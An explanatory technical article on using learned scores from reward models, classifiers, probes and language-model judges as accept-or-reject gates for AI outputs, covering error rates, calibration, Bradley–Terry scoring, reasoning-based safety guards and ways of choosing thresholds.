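# Learned quality scores as accept or reject gates for AI outputs

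## What an accept or reject gate is

An accept or reject gate is a rule that lets an AI system's output through only if a trained model gives it a high enough score. Many AI products use one. A chatbot drafts a reply, a classifier rates the draft for safety, and the user sees it only if the rating clears a cut-off. A code-review tool writes comments, a smaller model scores each one, and the tool posts those that score above the cut-off. Because the scoring model learned from examples, its scores are estimates, and the gate accepts some bad outputs and rejects some good ones.

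The generator is the model that produces the output, and the scorer is the model that rates it. The rating is the learned quality score, a number that estimates how good, correct or safe the output is. The scorer can be a reward model, trained on human preferences and usually on choices between two answers to the same prompt; a classifier trained on labelled examples; a probe, which is a small classifier that takes the generator's internal activations as input; or a general-purpose language model prompted to grade the output. The gate is the rule that compares the score with a threshold t. If s(x, y) is the score for output y on request x, the gate accepts y when s(x, y) ≥ t and rejects it otherwise.

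The score and the decision rule are separate design choices. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares two approaches. Developers can train the scorer to give calibrated probabilities and account for the costs of different errors only in the decision rule, or they can build those costs into the scorer's training. Calibrated scores match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the outputs scored 0.8 turn out to be good. (Engineers also use "calibration" to mean fitting a threshold on labelled data.) With the first approach, a company can tighten its gate by changing only the threshold. But Gans points out that if training has given good and bad cases nearly the same score, no threshold can separate them.

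The training labels determine what a quality score estimates. The software company Atlassian trained a classifier to score its AI code reviewer's comments, using more than 53,000 past comments. Each comment's label recorded whether the programmer later changed the line of code it was attached to. The score, from 0 to 1, therefore estimates how likely a comment is to prompt an edit, which is close to usefulness but different from correctness. The classifier that Atlassian describes reads only the comment's text, so it can't check the comment against the code.

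### What happens to a rejected output

The simplest way to handle a rejected output is to drop it. Atlassian and Uber both post only the comments that pass. In Uber's pipeline, described in *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025), a second prompt gives each AI-written review comment a confidence score, and the system discards those with low scores. Dropping outputs suits tasks where returning nothing is acceptable. A programmer loses little by getting three comments instead of five, but Uber found that engineers who see too many bad comments start to ignore the tool.

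When a gate rejects a chatbot's answer, the chatbot still has to reply, so the system can either generate another answer or refuse. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) draws candidate answers in small batches and stops as soon as one clears the threshold. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a check that scores how well a response is grounded in reference material and how relevant it is to the question. The check's technical reference, *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilterConfig*, lists two actions for a response that fails. The first replaces the response with a preset message. The second reports the failure but leaves the response unchanged, which makes the check a monitor rather than a gate.

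The remaining option is to hand the request to another model or a person. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that watch for restricted biology requests and harmful outputs. When a classifier flags either, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, and the user gets that model's answer. Anthropic also blocks some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, according to its help pages. Rho and Lee envision a customer-service chatbot that, as a last resort, passes the query to a human agent when it finds no acceptable reply. A "fallback" is whatever the user gets after a rejection, so a fixed refusal message also counts, and it is the cheapest to run.

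### Ranking, training rewards and exact checks

Scorers have other uses that are easy to confuse with gating. The most common is best-of-N ranking, in which the generator writes N outputs and the system returns the one the scorer rates highest. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes ranking, which selects the best of several candidates, from verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate on its own. The paper adds that people sometimes call rankers verifiers too, so a component's name is a poor guide to what it does. On hard prompts, all N outputs may be unacceptable. Ranking still returns what Rho and Lee call the "least bad" of them, while a gate with a sensible threshold returns none.

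Scorers also supply rewards in training. The scorer rates the generator's answers to prompts, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calculates that a run of 100,000 batches, with 512 prompts per batch and eight responses per prompt, involves about 400 million scorings. A single mistaken score in training changes the generator's weights only slightly, but at a gate it puts a bad answer in front of a user or withholds a good one.

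Other checks involve no learned estimate. A compiler determines whether a program compiles. A proof checker determines whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules, and Stroebl and colleagues class it as an "oracle" verifier because a proof that passes is certain to be correct. A proof checker can still fail a correct proof, for instance by running out of time. Both checks are also exact only about the property they test, so a program that compiles may still not do what the user asked for. Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, involve no machine learning either, but they are inexact. Stroebl and colleagues took programs that passed the standard tests of two coding benchmarks and ran them against much larger test suites. Some of the programs failed, and the weaker the model that wrote them, the more often they failed.

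### Two early systems

LaMDA, Google's large language model for dialogue, has an early documented gate (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022). A single network both generates and scores replies. After writing a candidate reply, the network processes a few more tokens that name an attribute, such as safety, and a rating. The score is the probability it assigns to the desired rating. To teach it the safety attribute, the team had crowdworkers hold 8,000 conversations with the model, and other crowdworkers judged the replies against a list of safety objectives. A reply counted as safe if, for each objective, at least two of three raters found no violation.

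When LaMDA answers a user, it generates several candidate replies and removes those whose safety score falls below a threshold. It then ranks the rest by a weighted sum of three quality scores and sends the top reply. The sum gives the probability that a reply is sensible three times the weight of the probability that it is specific or the probability that it is interesting. This is a gate followed by best-of-N selection. Because the gate comes first, an unsafe reply is rejected however interesting it is. A system built this way also needs a rule for when no candidate passes the gate.

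The share of safe replies rose from 88% for the pre-trained model to 94.6% for the version tuned for safety and quality, on 1,458 test turns from conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke the model. The gate doesn't account for all of that increase. Thoppilan and colleagues had also used the same scorers to cut 2.5 million turns of dialogue data to 800,000 good ones and then trained the generator on those, so the drafts were probably better before any filtering. They present LaMDA as a recipe for later production systems.

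The second system, which had live users, picks the best of several replies instead of gating them. Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe a chatbot built on a fine-tuned version of the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. It draws four replies by default, and the user gets the one that a reward model scores highest, even if all four score low. The abstract describes this as using the reward model to "reject low-scoring sample responses", but the method sets no minimum score.

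The Chai scorers were small, starting at 124 million parameters, and most of their labels came free from user behaviour, such as whether the user kept writing after a reply or pressed the retry button to get a different one. Irvine and colleagues then split live users at random between the chatbot with a scorer and the same chatbot without one. They reported that conversations were up to 70% longer with a scorer. In a thirty-day comparison, the scorer that predicted both continued conversation and no retry raised the share of users still active on day 30 by 30.3%, give or take 4.5 points, relative to no scorer.

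The choice of training label changed the results a good deal. A scorer trained only on whether the conversation continued lengthened conversations by 23.6% and improved day-30 retention by 12.1%. One trained only on retries lengthened conversations by 3.6% and improved retention by 24.7%. Scorers that predicted at least two or at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by roughly 9 to 10%, while one that predicted the full four stars had no clear effect. Irvine and colleagues take this as a sign that avoiding poor replies matters more than finding excellent ones. A gate relies on the same idea, but their chatbot had no threshold with which to test it. All these figures measure engagement, which may not reflect whether users got good answers.

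### Counting a gate's errors

A gate can err by accepting a bad output, called a false accept, or by rejecting a good one, called a false reject. How much each error matters depends on the base rate, the share of outputs that are good before gating.

If a gate receives 1,000 drafts, one per request, and 10% are bad, the base rate of good drafts is 90%. If it passes 90% of the good drafts and 20% of the bad ones, it accepts 810 good drafts and 20 bad ones, or 830 in all. Coverage, the share of requests for which the gate accepts some output, is then 83%. Selective risk, the share of accepted outputs that are bad, is 20 out of 830, or about 2.4%. The terms "coverage" and "selective risk" come from research on selective prediction, in which models may decline to answer.

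If the requests get harder and half the drafts are bad, a gate with the same scorer and threshold passes 450 good drafts and 100 bad ones. Coverage falls to 55%, and 18% of the drafts users see are bad.

| Out of 1,000 drafts | 10% bad | 50% bad | 90% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good drafts accepted | 810 | 450 | 90 |
| Bad drafts accepted (false accepts) | 20 | 100 | 180 |
| Good drafts rejected (false rejects) | 90 | 50 | 10 |
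| Coverage | 83% | 55% | 27% |
| Selective risk | 2.4% | 18% | 67% |

With g for the base rate, a for the share of good drafts that pass and b for the share of bad drafts that pass, the general formula is

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{(1-g)\,b}{g\,a + (1-g)\,b}$$

This gate divides the odds that a draft is bad by a/b, here 4.5, whatever the starting odds. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 40.5, even odds become 1 to 4.5, and odds of 9 to 1 become 2 to 1. In that last case, two thirds of the accepted drafts are bad even though the gate stopped 80% of the bad ones. Calculating what share of accepted outputs will be bad therefore requires the base rate as well as the scorer's two error rates. The calculation also assumes that the two pass rates stay constant. Harder requests may well produce bad drafts that are harder to spot, which further raises the risk that an accepted draft is bad.

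The share of good drafts among the rejections also changes. When 10% of drafts are bad, the gate rejects 170, and 90 of those are good. If rejected drafts go to a human reviewer, more than half of that person's queue didn't need review. When half the drafts are bad, only 50 of the 450 rejected drafts are good.

In this example, the gate rejects 10% of good drafts and accepts 20% of bad ones. This pair of error rates is the scorer's operating point at that threshold. With a higher threshold, the gate accepts fewer bad drafts but rejects more good ones. The scorer's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows its operating points at every threshold.

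### "False positive" and the direction of the score

"False positive" has opposite meanings in the two fields that study gates most, verifiers and safety classifiers. In work on verifiers, a positive is an output that passes, so a false positive is a false accept. Stroebl and colleagues use the term for an incorrect solution that gets past the verifier, and Rho and Lee use it for an unacceptable response that the scorer labels acceptable. In work on safety classifiers, a positive is an alarm, so a false positive is a false reject. When Anthropic writes about cutting false positives, it means harmless requests that set off the classifier. The meaning of "false negative" is reversed in the same way. Roy Choudhary and colleagues instead use "false positive" for any wrong or unimportant review comment the generator produces, whether or not the filter later catches it.

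A high score can be good or bad, depending on the gate. On the AWS grounding check, a high score is good, so raising the threshold blocks more responses. The filters that Google offers with its Gemini models rate the probability that content is unsafe, so a high score is bad and raising the threshold blocks less content. Google's *Safety settings* labels the option that blocks only high-probability content "Block few" and the one that also blocks low-probability content "Block most". A probability of harm h converts to a quality score of 1 − h, so blocking at h ≥ 0.7 is the same as accepting only quality scores above 0.3. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, its filters apply to the user's prompt as well as the model's response, so some rejections are caused by the prompt and not the response.

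## Whether a learned score can say that an output is good enough

A gate compares every score with the same threshold, so a score of 2.5 has to mean the same thing for a recipe as for a tax question. The usual way of training reward models, on annotators' choices between two answers to one prompt, doesn't guarantee this. Developers fit the choices with a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r is the score, the probability that an annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

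$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability, so a one-point lead gives 73% whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. Training adjusts r to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, and those probabilities depend only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. If a developer adds any quantity C(x) that depends only on the prompt x to the score of every answer to that prompt, it cancels in the subtraction and the training loss stays the same. The data therefore determine the difference between the two answers' scores but not their absolute level, which is why Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the Bradley–Terry model "underdetermined".

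Suppose two reward models score four answers. Prompt A has one good answer and one poor one, and both answers to prompt B are poor.

| | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, good answer | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Prompt A, poor answer | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Prompt B, poor answer | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Prompt B, even poorer answer | 3.0 | 0.0 |

Both models rank the answers to each prompt correctly, with the same one-point margins, so their training losses are equal. With the second model, a threshold of 1.5 makes no mistakes. With the first, a threshold of 2.5 rejects the only good answer and accepts both answers to prompt B. No threshold accepts only the good answer, because any threshold low enough to accept it also accepts those two. Best-of-N ranking would work equally well with either model because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

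Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of several reward models, but the median of five scores means little if each model has its own prompt-dependent offset, C(x). They therefore added to the loss a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. This determines C(x) but doesn't help a gate, because it pulls each pair's scores towards being centred on zero. Two excellent answers to one prompt then end up with around the same scores as two terrible answers to another.

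### How much absolute meaning emerges anyway

The loss alone does not determine which C(x) a trained network will have. The network also uses the same weights for every prompt, so if it has learned to give lower scores to recipes with factual errors, it probably does the same for tax advice. Some common scale could therefore emerge without anyone training for it.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested how well a single reward-score threshold selects helpful answers. It used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset with four answers per prompt and a human helpfulness rating from 0 to 4 for each answer. Six reward models with seven to eight billion parameters scored all 1,512 answers. For each model, *Poolwise* kept the top-scoring 30% of the whole pool, which amounts to applying one threshold to all prompts. The kept answers had average human ratings between 3.20 and 3.33,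 compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for selection by the human ratings themselves. The shared threshold therefore achieved roughly half of the possible gain.

Some of that gain could have come just from ranking answers well within each prompt. To check, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated 12 more answers to each prompt and subtracted their average score from the scores of the original four. This keeps the ranking within each prompt but removes most of the information about which prompts had better answers. The average rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The drop was 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three models trained on preference pairs, at least as large as for the three trained on ratings. The scores therefore contained some useful information for comparing answers across prompts, even when the training loss didn't require it. Noise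 in the subtracted averages may account for part of the drop.

The scores also vary from prompt to prompt in ways that human ratings don't. On a later dataset, HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores but almost none of the variance in the human ratings. Prompt length is one likely cause. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn prompts at the median length, 15 of 17 models gave clearly lower scores to answers to the longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while the human ratings hardly differed. A gate built on such a model would reject more answers to long prompts even though those answers are no worse.

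Most of the shortfall in the 30% test came from comparing answers to different prompts. A better choice of how many answers to keep from each prompt could have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points, even with the ranking within each prompt unchanged. Perfect ranking within prompts would have added only about 0.04 to 0.06 more. Each answer had a single rater, so part of the larger gain is noise that no scorer could predict, but the difference between the two gains is still big enough to matter. Reward-model benchmarks such as RewardBench mostly test the ranking of answers to the same prompt, where these models had little room to improve.

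### Training on absolute labels

If annotators rate each answer separately, C(x) is no longer free. Suppose a prompt has n answers with scores r and human ratings h, and the scorer learns by minimising the squared error. Writing e for the error r − h, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2$$

The first part of the loss depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt. The second part compares the prompt's average score with its average rating, so the loss rises when the two move apart.

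Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical small models with and without the second part of the loss. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained without it ordered 76.1% of within-prompt pairs correctly, against 75.3% for the model trained with the full loss. But when each model selected the top 30% of a pool drawn from 1,123 new prompts, the answers chosen by the model without the second part were rated 0.118 points lower, even though it had ranked pairs more accurately. In another experiment, on HelpSteer2, a model trained on ratings selected answers rated 0.180 points higher than those selected by a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same pairs of answers. These gains are modest on a scale from 0 to 4, but they required no extra data.

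Ratings cost money, and most users never give any, so *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from what users wrote next in 186,000 chatbot exchanges. A language model sorted these follow-up messages into four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and the reward model learned to predict the level. Its score is the expected level, from 1 to 4. Peng and colleagues want to be able to use one score threshold for all requests. They tested the model on 948 held-out exchanges with satisfied or dissatisfied users, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Because the two outputs usually answer different prompts, AUROC suits gates much better than pairwise accuracy. WildReward clearly beat the models trained on preference pairs.

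That test favoured WildReward because the test labels came from the same chat dataset as WildReward's training data and were produced by nearly the same process. The advantage didn't carry over to independent human ratings. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's HelpSteer test, the answers WildReward selected had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the other six models.

A score trained on absolute labels also reproduces the errors in those labels. Users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request, so Peng and colleagues had a language model find such complaints and correct the labels, changing only about 572 of them. With those corrections, the smaller WildReward model scored a correct refusal higher than a harmful answer 90.4% of the time. Without them, it did so 28.5% of the time. A threshold on the uncorrected score would have rejected many of the refusals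 that a safety team most wants to keep.

Developers can also keep pairwise comparisons but let annotators compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory doesn't require both answers to come from the same prompt. When an annotator compares answers to prompts A and B, the loss depends on C(A) − C(B), so the two prompts' scores can no longer shift independently. With enough comparisons linking the prompts, only one constant for the whole dataset remains free, and a developer can account for it when choosing the threshold. The paper also shows that, under a simple Gaussian assumption, answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than answers to the same prompt, which makes the comparisons easier. But annotators have to decide, for example, whether a mediocre poem is better than a slightly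 wrong bug fix, and they may well apply different standards.

### Letting annotators reject every answer

Rho and Lee give annotators one more choice, an "outside option" that means none of the answers is acceptable. The idea comes from economics, where models of consumer choice have to allow for people who buy nothing. For an answer y_i to prompt x, the annotator's utility is a fixed part $\tilde R(x,y_i)$ plus random noise, and the outside option y_0 has a utility of the same form. The annotator takes whichever option has the highest total. If the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that keeps the algebra simple, the choice probabilities take a form called the multinomial logit:

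$$P(\text{choose } y_i) = \frac{e^{\tilde R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{J} e^{\tilde R(x,y_j)}}$$

With two answers and no outside option, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. With the outside option, Rho and Lee measure every answer against it, defining $R(x,y_i) = \tilde R(x,y_i) - \tilde R(x,y_0)$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{\tilde R(x,y_0)}$ gives

$$P(\text{choose } y_i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R(x,y_j)}}, \qquad P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

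The 1 in the denominator is the outside option, whose score is now zero. The ratio of the two probabilities is $e^{R(x,y_i)}$, so

$$R(x,y_i) = \log \frac{P(\text{choose } y_i)}{P(\text{reject all})}$$

The score is the log-odds that an annotator picks this answer rather than rejecting every answer. A positive score counts as acceptable and a negative one as unacceptable. If a developer adds the same term C(x) to every answer's score, the score for rejecting every answer stays at zero, so the predicted share of rejections changes and the model fits the data worse.

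In the earlier example, scores of 4.0 and 3.0 for the two answers to prompt B would predict that only 1.3% of annotators reject both. If 80% actually do, training lowers the scores to about −1.7 and −2.7, which keeps the one-point gap but puts both answers below zero.

A score of zero represents different levels of quality on different prompts. Rho and Lee assume that people judge answers to factual questions more strictly than answers to creative ones, and the score measures each answer against the standard for its prompt. This is probably an advantage for a gate. Zero is still a lenient threshold, because the model predicts only a 50% chance that an annotator shown a single answer with that score would accept it, and many products would need a higher chance.

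The formula also assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is questionable when answers are similar. If one answer scores zero, the model predicts that half of annotators reject it. Adding an identical copy lowers the prediction to a third, although anyone who rejects an answer would presumably reject its copy. Generators often produce near-duplicates. If half of annotators reject such a pair, the fitted scores are about −0.7 each, even though half would accept either answer alone, which corresponds to a score of zero. Rho and Lee acknowledge the assumption and consider it tolerable for answers to a single prompt.

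Machine-learning teams often rebalance a dataset when one label is rare, and here that also moves the zero point. Suppose annotators reject both answers in 10% of cases and a team resamples the data until rejections make up half. By Rho and Lee's formula for the bias, every score drops by about 2.2. An answer that 90% of people would accept then scores roughly zero, and the gate rejects many good answers.

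The derivation is sound, but there is little evidence that it holds in practice. Rho and Lee's experiment on thresholds and sample counts used film reviews and simulated annotators. A sentiment classifier supplied the true scores, and the simulation added the kind of noise that the model assumes, which real annotators may not produce. Some suitable human data exist, because annotators for the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could mark both answers as invalid, but its creators used those labels only to remove examples before training.

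### Fitting a judge's probabilities

Developers can ask a language model judge directly whether an answer is correct and use the probability it gives to "correct" as the score. This probability has an obvious meaning on every prompt, but it's often wrong. Judges tend to be overconfident, and changing the order of the options can change the result.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, correct both faults. Their judge is a model with 26 billion parameters and an added output layer, which the company FuturixAI trained to give probabilities over a list of named options. They ask each question twice, with the options in either order, and average the two probabilities. They then apply a Platt fit, which adjusts a probability p with two fitted numbers a and b:

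$$p_{\text{fitted}} = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

For the main experiments, they chose a and b using 1,024 labelled answers to mathematics problems, though about 100 labels gave nearly the same quality in other tests. This changed a raw probability of 0.90 to about 0.85. They also adjusted the scores of an ordinary judge in the same way, which changed a raw 0.90 to 0.69. For that judge, they used the language model on which FuturixAI had built its own judge and read the probability of the next word.

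Agnihotri and Kapoor then froze both fits and scored 25,600 answers that a different generator produced during its training. The average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 7.4 percentage points for their judge and 14.1 for the ordinary one. They also compared the two judges with a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs.

| | Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge | Ordinary judge | Reward model |
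|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, correct against incorrect answers (PPE) | 0.809 | 0.709 | 0.708 |
| Accuracy on preference pairs (RM-Bench) | 89.1% | 84.8% | 95.1% |
| Accuracy when choosing the best answer (RewardBench 2) | 85.2% | 84.7% | 89.4% |

The reward model was the best of the three at choosing between answers to the same prompt, but it had the lowest AUROC, by a small margin, for separating correct answers from incorrect ones across prompts. Treating σ(r), where r is its raw score, as the probability that an answer was correct gave an average prediction of 90%, when only 47% of the answers were correct. This mismatch is unsurprising because σ(r) is the probability of beating an imaginary answer with a score of zero, and Bradley–Terry training gives zero no particular meaning.

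A Platt fit can correct the probabilities but not the order of the scores, because a higher raw score always gives a higher fitted one as long as a is positive. In the example with prompts A and B, the poor answer at 4.0 would stay above the good answer at 2.0 after any such fit. To remove C(x), a fit needs some information about the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried fits that used each prompt's average score as a separate input, but found no clear improvement over raw scores on new prompts.

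### Reasoning guards and saturated scores

Safety classifiers learn from labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" on individual texts, so the Bradley–Terry problem doesn't arise. Many are language models that write the label as their first word, and developers use the probability of that word as the score. *TWGuard* (2026) describes this procedure for Llama Guard, a widely used family of safety classifiers. Some newer guards write their reasoning before the label, which can make their scores almost useless for setting a threshold.

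*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares a reasoning guard with ResponseGuard, a smaller classifier that gives its score without writing anything. At their normal settings, the two detect harmful responses about equally well. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall (the share of harmful content caught), are 76.6 for the reasoning guard and 77.3 for ResponseGuard. But 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores are at zero or one, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changes almost nothing. When allowed to reject only 1% of harmless content, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. ResponseGuard's scores spread over the whole range, and its predicted probabilities were off by 4.3 percentage points on average, or 1.5 after a one-number correction.

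The two guards differ in more than reasoning, so the comparison alone doesn't show that reasoning is the cause. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested this more directly by switching reasoning on and off in the same models. With reasoning, a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 76.9% of unsafe text at its default threshold but also flagged 15.3% of safe text. When they raised the threshold until it flagged only 1% of safe text, it caught 13.8% of unsafe text. Without reasoning, it caught 40.0% at the same 1% limit, although its overall accuracy was lower.

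Chegini and colleagues stopped a model's reasoning after each token and asked for the label at that point. In one case, the model's probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% at the start of its reasoning to 99% at the end. On average, the probability climbed steadily when the model wrongly flagged safe text. These mistakes ended up with nearly the same score as the correct detections, so no threshold could separate them.

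Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 doesn't solve this. The results below are for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Chegini and colleagues used without further training.

| Unsafe text caught when 1% of safe text is flagged | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the label's probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Score from the stated number | 10.0% | 15.5% |

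The stated numbers ranked texts much as the probabilities did, with a correlation above 0.8. But models tend to reuse a few round values, so a small change in the threshold can accept or reject many texts at once. On several datasets, the stated number caught nothing at the 1% limit. Quality ratings from judges clump in the same way. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rate answers from 1 to 5, the most probable rating was 5 for 77% of them. They instead used the average of the five ratings, weighted by their probabilities, which gives a finer score.

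Reasoning doesn't always hurt at strict thresholds. On CovidQA, a test of whether answers stick to their sources, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without it, at the 1% limit. With reasoning, it made so few false alarms there that a strict threshold only slightly reduced the share it caught. Averaging the scores from both modes raised the figure to 79.2%, and on other datasets the average roughly matched or beat the better mode. Averaging requires a second run of the model, but this adds little compute compared with the reasoning. Most of these results come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest reasoning models may behave differently.

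### Good ranking with a poor threshold

A scorer can rank outputs well, give accurate probabilities, or have acceptable error rates at the threshold in use, and none of these guarantees the others. A scorer that gave every output the same score, the overall proportion of good outputs, would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell good outputs from bad ones. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports a less extreme case among general-purpose language models used as content moderators. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the smallest calibration error but missed the most harmful content, 54% of it. Llama-3.1-8B missed only 8% but flagged 85% of the harmless content. Correcting each model's probabilities with a single fitted number, called a temperature, reduced calibration errors to between about a third and a sixth of their previous size but did not change any decisions.

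Strong classifiers can also be badly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard was one of the best guards in its tests at separating safe from unsafe content. Yet Qwen3Guard was wrong with more than 90% confidence on a substantially larger share of the test examples than LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own guard. A team that sent only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would miss these errors.

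On hard mathematics problems, which the generator got right only 17% of the time, Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge ranked answers well, but its probabilities were inaccurate and its error rates were poor. Its AUROC was 0.89, so it usually scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. But its average probability was 0.28, well above 0.17, because its probabilities had been fitted on a mix of easier problems. At a threshold of 0.5, it marked only 65% of the correct answers as correct, along with 9 to 10% of the incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 such answers, a gate with these error rates would accept about 110 correct ones and 80 incorrect ones, so roughly four in ten accepted answers would be wrong. It would also reject about 60 of the 170 correct answers.

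## How a threshold is chosen

Teams choose thresholds in four main ways. They can derive one from how harmful each type of error is, set a limit on one error rate, certify a threshold statistically on labelled outputs, or start from a number in a provider's documentation.

### From the costs of errors

The standard derivation is Chow's rule, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces to a paper that Chow published in 1970. Suppose that showing a bad output costs L, that any rejection costs r, and that showing a good output costs nothing. If an output is good with probability p, accepting it costs (1 − p)L on average and rejecting it costs r. The gate should accept whenever accepting is no more expensive than rejecting:

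$$(1-p)L \le r \iff p \ge 1-\frac{r}{L}$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the harm of accepting a bad answer and the harm of a rejection. If accepting a bad answer does 20 times as much harm as a rejection, the threshold is 0.95, and if it does five times as much, 0.80. If a rejection does at least as much harm as accepting a bad answer, the gate should accept everything.

The cost r depends on the fallback. It includes wages and delay for a human reviewer, and the chance of another bad answer for a weaker model. The cost can also vary between requests, so *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as a function c(x) of the input. The threshold then varies too, and is lower for requests where a refusal does more harm.

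Rejecting a bad output may also cause a smaller loss than rejecting a good one. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by setting the threshold at B/(G + B), where G is the benefit of accepting a good output instead of rejecting it, and B is the benefit of rejecting a bad output instead of accepting it. Chow's rule is the case where G = r and B = L − r. If rejecting a bad output causes no loss, G = r and B = L, and the two thresholds above become 0.952 and 0.833. The distinction therefore has little effect on the threshold when L is much larger than r.

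Chow's rule needs a score that is a probability, at least near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.80, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. But suppose outputs that score 0.95 are good only 80% of the time. With L = 20r, accepting one results in an average loss of 4r, four times the loss from rejecting it. Scores can also be too low. Subramani and colleagues imagine a scorer that gives 0.75 to every correct answer and 0.25 to every incorrect one. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two perfectly, but Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.9 rejects everything.

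Their experiments with six language models show both problems. They tested two scores: the probability that the generator assigned to its own output, and a score from a probe on the generator's activations. They rated how well each score supports accept or reject decisions on a scale from 0 (every decision wrong) to 1 (every decision right), with errors weighted by severity.

| | Errors cheap (thresholds below 1/3) | Errors expensive (thresholds above 2/3) |
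|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, generator's own probability | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Multiple-choice questions, probe | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Calls to software tools, generator's own probability | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Calls to software tools, probe | 0.90 | 0.88 |

On multiple-choice questions, the generator's own probability did badly when errors were heavily penalized, as one would expect from an overconfident score. On tool calls, it did badly when errors were lightly penalized, which suggests that it was too low. This is plausible because the score is the product of all the token probabilities, which shrinks as the output gets longer.

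A team with labelled outputs can choose a threshold without estimating probabilities, by computing the total cost at each threshold and picking the lowest. This amounts to choosing a point on the ROC curve. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) reports that ROC-based rules are equivalent to Chow's rule in theory and have done better on real datasets, where nobody knows the exact probabilities. The best threshold depends on the base rate of bad outputs. Take the earlier gate that passes 90% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones, and let L = 20r. When 10% of 1,000 drafts are bad, the gate accepts 20 bad drafts and rejects 170 drafts, which costs 570r in total. Rejecting everything would cost 1,000r. When half the drafts are bad, the same gate costs 2,450r, so the company would do better to switch the generator off or use a much stricter threshold.

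Many teams can't assign a value to L. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver. Few people could say how many unnecessary handovers are as bad as one missed hazard.

### A budget for one error rate

A team can choose a threshold by deciding how many errors of one kind it will tolerate, instead of weighing how bad each kind is. To reject at most about 1% of good outputs, it collects 1,000 outputs that people have judged good, sorts their scores, and puts the threshold just above the tenth lowest. The score doesn't have to be a probability, and the team doesn't need bad examples or the base rate.

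The false accept rate then depends on the scorer. The safety classifier that Chegini and colleagues tested missed most unsafe text at a 1% false-reject budget, with or without reasoning. The false accept rate can be very low on an easier task. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) let a detector for unfamiliar images reject up to 5% of the familiar ones, which were small pictures from a standard ten-class dataset. It still caught more than 99% of the images from another dataset. A false-reject budget is therefore very little help in judging safety until someone has measured the false accept rate.

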